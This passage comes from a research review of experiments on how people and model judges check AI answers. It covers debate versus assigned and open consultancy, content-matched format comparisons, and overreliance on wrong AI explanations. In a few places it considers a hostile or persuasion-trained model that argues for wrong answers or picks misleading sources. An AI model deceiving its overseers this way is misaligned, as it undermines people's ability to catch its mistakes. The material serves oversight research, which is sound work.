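Abstentions rose sharply, but judges gave up many more correct answers than wrong ones. Without arguments, accuracy on the questions they answered rose only from 81% to 82%. With arguments, it rose from 78% to 82%, which removed the small disadvantage arguments had under the milder incentive. That disadvantage wasn't statistically significant, but the pattern shows how a comparison of formats could depend on the penalty.

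Money may not have caused the whole change. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The researchers therefore also told judges that abstaining was an important part of the task and that they wouldn't lose work for doing it often. Experimenters who want judges to be cautious should probably tell them so as well as pay them for it.

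### What feedback teaches

Telling judges the correct answer after each item helps them learn the task, but they can also learn patterns that help only in the experiment. If planted errors usually appear as a changed number near the end, a judge may notice after a few corrections and stop reading the rest. Judges also learn from feedback roughly what share of the answers is wrong. If only one format shows a cue, such as an awkward sentence that disappears when the solution becomes a graph, feedback will give that format an unfair advantage.

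Michael and colleagues gave feedback after every debate to make judges as effective as possible in a limited number of sessions. They also held group reviews, in which judges shared tactics. One was to ask an AI debater for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending a wrong answer might give something away. This tactic may work only on that model. The researchers acknowledge that feedback will not always be available when people use debate in practice.

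Khan and colleagues gave judges feedback only during a week of training, on 24 easier questions about magazine articles. This is closer to supervising a system whose answers nobody can check, because people can still practise on problems they know how to solve.

Their judges did at least as well with debate without continual feedback as Michael and colleagues' judges did with it, so it isn't essential. Parrish and colleagues' judges also received continual feedback, but the arguments still didn't help them. These studies differed in too many other ways to show how much feedback matters, and none of them randomly assigned which judges received it.

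Payments can also give judges feedback. In the two-turn experiment, judges saw the bonus they had earned on each question, which told them whether they had been right. Experimenters can avoid this by calculating a bonus for each item but showing judges only the total at the end. To measure the effect of feedback, they can give it to half of the judges in every format. If accuracy rises during the session only for the judges who get feedback, a final set of items with a different type of error will show whether those judges learned to check answers or only to spot the type of error in the earlier items.

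## Choosing a comparison condition and matching what the formats contain

An experiment can measure how well a format works only relative to a comparison condition, and the choice of comparison can change the size of the difference or even reverse it. When language models judged Khan and colleagues' story debates, they were right 76% of the time. That is 28 points better than with no help (48%) and 22 points better than with consultancy (54%), but about 17 points worse than a model that could read the whole story (92.5%).

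### From no help to debate

| Condition | What the judge gets | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the possible answers | What judges already know |
| Answer only | The system's answer as well | Compared with no help, the value of knowing what the system thinks |
| Source only | The document or data, without the system's support | Whether a format is better than letting judges look for themselves |
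| One advocate | An argument for one answer | Compared with answer only, the effect of a one-sided argument |
| Two independent advocates | An argument for each answer, written without sight of the other | Compared with one advocate, the effect of hearing both sides |
| Debate | An argument for each answer, with replies | Compared with two independent advocates, the effect of the replies |

An experiment that includes only the first and last of these conditions can show that debate helps, but not why. The judge in a debate has the system's knowledge, evidence for both answers and the replies, and any of these could explain the improvement.

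Comparing a format with no help can also make the format look useful even when judges would be more accurate if they always accepted the system's answer. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have scored higher by always agreeing with it (p = 0.007). The score for always agreeing is a useful minimum for overall accuracy, and an experimenter can calculate it without recruiting anyone because it equals the share of the system's answers that are correct.

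Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the model's answer was wrong.

The study also shows why the system's answer should stay fixed during a conversation. The researchers recorded the model's answer to each question in advance, and in 72 conversations the participant answered correctly even though the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the chat, so the participant may only have followed its advice.

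A source-only condition is often the hardest to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included three sets of questions about articles that normally only the advocates could read. Every model judge did best when it had the article and no advocate. People may not have time to read a long source, so a source-only group should get the same time as the other groups. Parrish and colleagues' snippet condition falls between source only and two advocates, because judges had the passage and both sides' quotations but no arguments.

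### Letting the advocate choose a side

In most of the consultancies described so far, the researchers assigned the advocate an answer that was correct half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this makes assigned consultancy a weak comparison for debate, because if debate beats it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

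In open consultancy, the advocate chooses its own side. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person reads one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should use this version instead of consultancy with an assigned side, provided they train the model to be as convincing as possible.

Let c₁ be how convincing the judge would find the best case for the correct answer, and c₀ how convincing the judge would find the best case for the wrong one. A model that is rewarded for convincing the judge, and can predict both values, will argue for the correct answer whenever c₁ > c₀, even if it would otherwise deceive. Assigned consultancy can beat chance only under the same condition, so researchers lose little by letting the model choose. The exception is when c₁ = c₀, because a hostile model could then pick the wrong answer every time,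 whereas the judge would still be right half the time under assigned consultancy.

Roger adds that open consultancy might even beat debate when the model can't predict what will convince the judge. Suppose correct answers are only slightly easier to defend on average. A debate judge would often pick the wrong side because that side happened to argue better, but in open consultancy the model's best policy would be to always defend the correct answer.

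A researcher who replied to the post objected that there may be no reason to expect c₁ > c₀ when a judge hears only one side. Someone who knows little mathematics might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, a plausible argument that it is irrational. In a debate, the same person would have to compare the two arguments. If the objection is right, how convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge sees, so results from one condition can't be used to predict results in another.

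Most experiments with open consultancy have also skipped the training that Roger's argument requires. *Confirmation bias* acknowledges this about its own version.

Changing from assigned to open consultancy reversed a result in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine sets of questions, some with a hidden article, some without and one with images. The researchers studied open consultancy without collecting new data, by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the advocate model gave when asked directly.

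Debate had no such lead over open consultancy. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The consultant had chosen correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images, so judges who agreed with it were usually right.

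When the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate than in open consultancy, but they did slightly worse in debate when it chose the correct one. An average over mostly correct answers hides this difference, so an experiment that uses open consultancy should report results for correct and wrong choices separately.

Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. The researchers suspect that the chosen answers came from harder questions. Another possible reason is that models argue better for what they believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found in debates. Assigned consultancy may therefore understate how convincing a model's sincere mistakes are.

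Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the advocate is right. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives the correct answer after hearing an advocate for it, and p₀ the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an advocate for that one. Their agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means an advocate who wants to be believed does better by telling the truth. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and one model judge, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than no advocate. Comparing debate with consultancy on these problems would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of debate over no advocate.

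### What a second advocate adds

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used two new kinds of consultancy to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the replies. They trained a small language model to argue about the QuALITY stories and tested it on 433 questions with a model as the judge.

| Condition | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
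|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, from consultants who never see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers, with a second turn for replies | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer an 80% probability after hearing a case for it, but only 40% after hearing a case for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, the judge is right in the first session and wrong in the second. The average probability for the correct answer is 60%, so the ensembled verdict is right.

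Debate beat single consultancy by nine points but double consultancy by only two, so most of its advantage came from judges hearing both sides, and at most two points came from debaters replying to each other. Judges were just as accurate in one-turn debates, where debaters can't reply. The two-point gap may instead come from training, because the researchers trained the debaters with an opponent and the consultants without one. During training, the debaters came to quote more of the story and the consultants less.

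Arnesen and colleagues also tried not to make single consultancy too easy to beat. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They trained the judge on earlier human verdicts so that it would agree less often. Without this training, debate's lead over single consultancy would probably have been larger.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a similar series of conditions for programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. A stronger model wrote the solution and could argue for it, while a critic chose whether to agree or disagree, so neither had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

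The paper scores judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. The table shows results for one pair of models on 976 programming problems. The researchers later repeated the judging with simpler instructions, and again with a stronger judge and the original instructions.

| Condition | Original judge | Simpler instructions | Stronger judge |
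|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Answer with the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The critic's opening speech produced the whole benefit. The judge's score in full debate barely changed across the three versions, but debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.14 to 0.07 with simpler instructions and to 0.03 with a stronger judge. The original instructions told the judge to treat the solution's defence as biased and to work through an example independently, which seems to have led the weaker judge to reject correct solutions when there was no critic. A researcher who tested only the original version would have reported twice the benefit found with simpler instructions.

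Debate beat open consultancy by 0.14 and 0.16 with two of the other four pairs of models, and the difference was not significant with the remaining two.

The same paper reports a preliminary test of double consultancy on two pairs of models. Adding a second consultant changed macro-F1 by +0.021 with one pair (p = 0.24) and −0.056 with the other (p = 0.003). The paper concludes that extra one-sided argument can't replace a critic. Only the first pair tests this, because with the second pair debate had no advantage over single consultancy.

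These results don't contradict those of Arnesen and colleagues, because the two experiments use the name "double consultancy" for different conditions. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the two consultants always defended opposite answers. In the 2026 test, each consultant wrote and defended its own solution, so both could be correct or both wrong, and the judge might never see an argument against either. Researchers who use this condition should state whether the two consultants have to disagree.

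### When the comparison condition makes judges worse

A format can beat consultancy because it helps judges or because consultancy harms them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers recorded judges' verdicts before and after each session, which makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed whether factual claims about the disease were true in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The consultant was assigned a side at random.

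| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The final gap has three parts:

final gap = gain with debate − gain with consultancy + difference at the start.

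For judges with mainstream beliefs, the gap is 6.9 + 7.5 + 0.8 = 15.2 points, about half of which comes from the harm that consultancy did. For sceptical judges, it is 7.0 − 5.0 + 2.7 = 4.7 points, more than half of which existed before the sessions began.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although the paper's abstract says that the improvement was greatest among people with mainstream beliefs. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy.

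Assigned consultancy inherently does some harm to accuracy whenever judges start above chance. A judge who is right 63% of the time and then adopts the view of a consultant who is right half the time will end up at 50%. The mainstream judges also happened to get slightly more wrong consultants (119) than right ones (108).

The paper's breakdown of the consultancies makes it possible to estimate what a better consultant would have done. Judges finished with the right verdict in 183 of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant (83.9%) and 86 of the 230 with a wrong one (37.4%). If the consultant is correct with probability r, and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy will be

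83.9% × r + 37.4% × (1 − r).

This reaches debate's 70.1% when r is about 0.70, so a consultant who was right on more than 70% of the claims would have beaten debate on overall accuracy. This estimate is rough because a consultant's own mistakes might be harder to spot than assigned ones. Judges would still have accepted many of the wrong answers.

Recording verdicts before and after each session is an easy way to detect this kind of harm. However, some of the seven-point gain with debate could come from thinking about the claim for longer, since sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. Another group could spend the same time reconsidering the claim without AI help. Subtracting that group's gain from the seven points would leave the part due to the debate.

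### Length, detail and information

Even with a good comparison condition, two formats may differ in content as well as presentation. Suppose a system answers that a town's bridge opened in 1931 and quotes the council's minutes. Making the same point in twice as many words adds length. Mentioning that the minutes run to 14 pages adds irrelevant detail. Quoting a newspaper report of the opening adds information, because it gives the judge another reason to accept the date.

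Length and detail can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. The explanations came in three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

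Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that participants did equally well with both.

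This result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of detail, because the long explanations also gave more reasons. In addition, the confidence expressed in an explanation didn't depend on whether the answer was likely to be right. Each question appeared with "I am sure" for some participants and "I am not sure" for others, which would have made it hard to tell correct answers from wrong ones, however long the explanation was.

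The same data show that a few words accurately conveying the model's confidence can help more than a long explanation. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the judgements in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right. In those judgements, participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a separate group who had seen the model's ordinary explanations.

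If a new format is longer than the one it replaces, people may accept more answers because of the length alone. The false acceptance rate would rise and the false rejection rate would fall, as if the format had made judges more trusting.

### Matching by words, time or facts

Experimenters can try to make formats comparable by matching their word count, reading time or facts, but each method leaves something else free to vary.

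| What the formats share | What can still differ | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Number of facts, reading time, content shown without words | Comparing kinds of text when length might sway the judge |
| Reading time | Number of words and facts | Finding the best use of a judge's limited time |
| Facts | Length, reading time, order and emphasis | Finding out whether presentation itself matters |

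Matching by word count is the simplest method, and Khan and colleagues' 900-word cap on transcripts is an example. But formats differ in how many words they need for each fact. If a quotation takes 20 words and a point in a debate takes 40, a 120-word limit allows six quotations but only three points, so the quotations might do better because they give the judge twice as much evidence. Word counts are also a poor measure of what diagrams contain, since an arrow can replace a sentence. A cap is an even weaker control than equal word counts, because one format may use all of its words while another stops early.

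Matching by reading time works for both text and diagrams. It lets a dense format include more facts, which is fair if supervisors will have a fixed time for each answer. The experimenter has to measure reading times in a pilot, because estimates based on word counts will be poor for equations and graphs. Even then, slow readers will get through less of a long format than fast ones.

Giving both formats the same facts comes closest to isolating the effect of format. *Graphionale* (2026) compared graph explanations with written ones that contained the same information as the graph's boxes. It also added headings and bullet points to the text so that the two would be similarly organised. Without them, a difference between the two might have come from how well each was organised.

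The lines in a graph can still add information. A line from step 2 to step 5 shows that step 5 depends on step 2, which a judge reading the text may have to work out. To test only the visual layout, the experimenter should state these connections in the text too.

Matching a debate with a single explanation in this way makes less sense, because the opponent's evidence is part of what a debate provides. A plain list of the facts from both sides is a better match. For the story debates, the equivalent would be quotations without arguments.

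### How to isolate the format

The following procedure keeps the content as similar as possible:

1. Fix the answer to each question before creating any formats. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the same initial solution in every matched condition. Otherwise, one format may look better because its answers are different, as could have happened with the GPT-4 diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists.
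2. Write a list of everything the judge should be able to learn. Each entry should be a single claim. The list should include connections between steps, any statement of uncertainty and, for a wrong answer, the error itself.
3. Turn the list into each format, with instructions to add nothing and leave nothing out. If a model does this, generate all the material in advance, as the researchers did for *To Believe or Not To Believe*, so that every judge sees the same version.
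4. Have someone who hasn't seen the list read each version and write down every claim it makes. Comparing these claims with the list will reveal additions and omissions. Colours, headings and the order of the items also count if they suggest which parts matter or where an error might be.
5. Remove the additions where possible. Where a format can't work without them, create another condition that gives the same extra facts in plain text.
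6. Check correct and wrong answers separately. If a diagram leaves out a fact only when the answer is wrong, judges can learn to reject the sparser diagrams.

The extra condition in step 5 separates the benefit of the added facts from the benefit of the format. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with plain text, 78% with plain text and the extra facts, and 82% with a graph that includes those facts. The facts account for eight points and the graph for four. Without the extra condition, the researcher would credit the graph with all 12.

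Zhou and colleagues' interactive graph beat plain text by 12 points, but the graph also had colours and a summary of the problem. They did not include a group who read plain text with the same summary, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the summary. A static version of the graph would test whether some of it also came from the interaction.

Plain text with extra facts is usually longer than plain text alone, so length could explain part of the eight-point gain in the example. To check, the experimenter can give another group the plain text with the same number of words of accurate but irrelevant detail added. This requires more judges, so it is worth doing only if the extra text is long.

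### Changing the text around a fixed answer

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) kept an answer fixed and changed the evidence that came with it. Problems with an AI research assistant for a historical archive prompted the study. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched only 20 of the 4,772 matches and reported "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant had no way to detect that there were more.

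The experiment used 40 such cases. For each one, Jeffries wrote a false answer, such as the claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three AI models then checked the answer against the tool's output, once with the incomplete wording and once with a clearer version, which began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". The cases covered four kinds of omission. For three, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks with the incomplete wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clearer one. For the fourth, in which the assistant confused two numbering systems, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

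This effect can't be attributed to wording alone, because the clearer version also contains facts that the incomplete version lacks. A program checked all 80 texts and found the required facts present in every clear version and missing from every incomplete one. An experimenter comparing formats would want such a check to find no differences in content.

A further test separated the effect of the missing facts from the effect of the question the models had to answer. It used 46 false answers that AI assistants had given after reading the incomplete wording. The models judged each answer using the tool's original output, either alone or with the missing facts added. The table shows how often they accepted the false answers.

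| Question | Original output only | Original output with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The models could reject every false answer without rewording of the tool's output, as long as they had the missing facts and the right question. Rewording may still have helped in the main test, but the facts alone could have been enough.

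The wording of the question mattered because a model asked whether an answer is supported may reasonably consider only the tool's output and ignore the added facts. Human judges could read the instructions the same way. If one format leads them to judge whether the answer follows from the evidence shown, and another whether it is true, their verdicts will differ even when the facts are the same. Experimenters should therefore ask every group the same question, namely whether the answer is correct.

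## Explanations and the acceptance of wrong AI recommendations

Much of the evidence on whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes comes from research on AI-assisted decision-making. In the standard experiment, a person sees a case, such as a loan application, with an AI system's recommendation and sometimes an explanation, and then makes the final decision. Researchers usually call accepting a wrong recommendation "overreliance" and rejecting a correct one "underreliance". These are much the same two errors that a checking experiment looks at.

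The main difference is that the person can ignore the AI and solve the case alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of how this affects the results. Two people classify images with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let them recognise perfectly when it is right. When it is wrong, they classify the image themselves. The person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%, and the person who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%. Their final accuracy differs by 27 points even though both check the AI perfectly.

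Agreement with the AI can also overstate acceptance, because people may reach the same wrong answer independently. Suppose people working alone get 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. On similar questions, they will agree with about 40% of the AI's wrong answers even if they never look at what the AI answered. To allow for this, the experimenter needs a group that answers the same questions without the AI.

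### An AI no more accurate than the people it advises

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies usually did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, which was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they check its answers.

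Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 85% to 87% for people in a pilot. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

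Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. Participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

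On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages hide opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation raised accuracy by two points on those 42 and lowered it by ten points on the other eight, overall accuracy would change by less than a tenth of a point.

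The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already recognise the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to distrust the AI.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the analysed comments, 17 participants described doing so, while 29 described using the explanations to skim the text faster.

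### Agreeing too often, or at the wrong times

Someone can agree with an AI as often as it is right and still make poor decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on eight of 12 yes-or-no cases. A person who agrees with it on only those eight cases gets all 12 right. A person who agrees with four of its correct answers and all four of its wrong ones also agrees eight times, but gets only four cases right.

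Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They measure reliance only on cases where the AI's answer differs from the one the person would have given alone:

reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

They then compare three scores. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows, in each case, whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right, and follows that one. Rₘ is the score of the same decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. B is the participants' actual score. Their shortfall has two parts:

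R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B).

The first part, the reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second, the discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data from Bansal et al., they found that participants had followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to. No type of explanation significantly reduced this loss or the loss from over-reliance. If so, participants needed help seeing which answers were wrong, and making them more suspicious of the AI would have gained little.

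The size of the discrimination loss is less informative, because the main calculation compares participants with a decision-maker who in effect knows how each question turned out, a standard nobody could reach from the explanations alone. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate of the ideal score.

### Making people think before they see advice

One way to get people to examine an explanation is to make them think about the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

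Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Designs that encourage thinking |
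|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that encouraged people to think reduced the harm from wrong AI suggestions, but people still did much better on those questions without the AI. The designs made almost no difference to average accuracy, and participants found them more complex. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong.

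Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations caused any of the harm. The wrong suggestions might have misled people just as often on their own.

Later work with language models found a similar trade-off. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced the acceptance of wrong answers in one experiment. These changes often slowed people down and did not reliably make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

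In a checking experiment, asking judges for their own answer before showing them the AI's could make them more careful, so their false acceptance rate would be lower than in ordinary use. The experimenter should use the same procedure for every format and, if possible, test a second group that sees the AI's answer immediately.

### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

Thinking harder may not help if a wrong explanation looks sound. Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. The verdicts in ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims.

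| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen nothing. Comparing only average accuracy and speed would hide this and make the explanation look like the better format.

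Showing arguments for both verdicts instead of a single explanation raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong but lowered accuracy by 14 points when the explanation was right. With 22% of the explanations wrong, the net effect would be a loss of about six points. Assuming people responded in the same way, showing both arguments would give higher overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the single explanations were wrong (14/(14 + 21)).

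Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. This was even though people with both took longest, about 2.7 minutes per claim, and many said they had based their decision on the passages.

These comparisons are rough because each condition had 16 people and only about 70 judgements of claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly. Those claims were also harder to check because their passages were more likely to lack some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT was right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and 67.6% when they didn't.

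### When checking is much easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. For example, reading an explanation of an LSAT question may take about as much effort as answering the question. If they are right, explanations should help when they make checking much easier than solving the problem, or when people have more to gain from a correct answer.

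They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a path to the AI's chosen exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In the first study, a highlighted path reduced the acceptance of wrong answers on hard mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares. It made no difference on easy mazes, which people could solve without help. On medium mazes, the researchers expected a reduction, but the result was inconclusive.
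- The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.
- The third study made the mistake more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Participants then accepted none of the wrong answers, but only 15 people saw this version.
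- In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.
- The fifth study asked people to choose between working with an explanation for less money and without one for more. They gave up more to have the highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for the highlighted path than for written directions.

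People may earn little extra by checking the AI's answers. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 80% of the time can raise their accuracy by at most 20 percentage points by checking. Perfect checking is therefore worth 0.2 cents per maze with a 1-cent bonus and 10 cents with a 50-cent bonus.

These studies show that explanations can reduce the acceptance of wrong answers, but mazes are an unusually favourable test. A wrong answer always came with a path that crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the mistake. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer without leaving such an obvious sign. Participants had also seen the AI make mistakes during training, which gave them a reason to check.

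### Sources and contradictions in language model answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help people more than an explanation. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from an invented model, half of which were wrong. Each response included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

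| Theta's response | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Some of the increase may be due to length, since the bare answer was a single sentence. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a checkable format should.

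People still agreed with most of the wrong answers in every condition, largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants had answered correctly. On a two-option question, this means most people already favoured the wrong answer. The study is therefore more useful for comparing formats than for estimating how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use.

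Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain the difference. The links were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, so they could expose a wrong answer, but a model trained to persuade might learn to pick links that support its mistakes.

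Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But the contradictions occurred on only three questions, so they may have been easier questions for other reasons. In the study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

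Two studies from 2026 also suggest that people benefit from seeing evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, retrieved passages led to fewer mistaken acceptances than an AI explanation did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people accepted no more wrong answers with explanations than without them. Participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. In Si et al., by contrast, a wrong explanation seemed to mislead people even when they had the passages.

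### Do explanations help only when people can verify the answer?

Fok and Weld propose that these results are mixed because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, a path through a maze is quick to check, even though it is hard to find. But highlighted words in a film review don't settle whether the review is positive, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still dislike the film.

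To support this account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five cases where they judged that verification was possible, and in three of the other 24. In those three, people also did better than both when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation.

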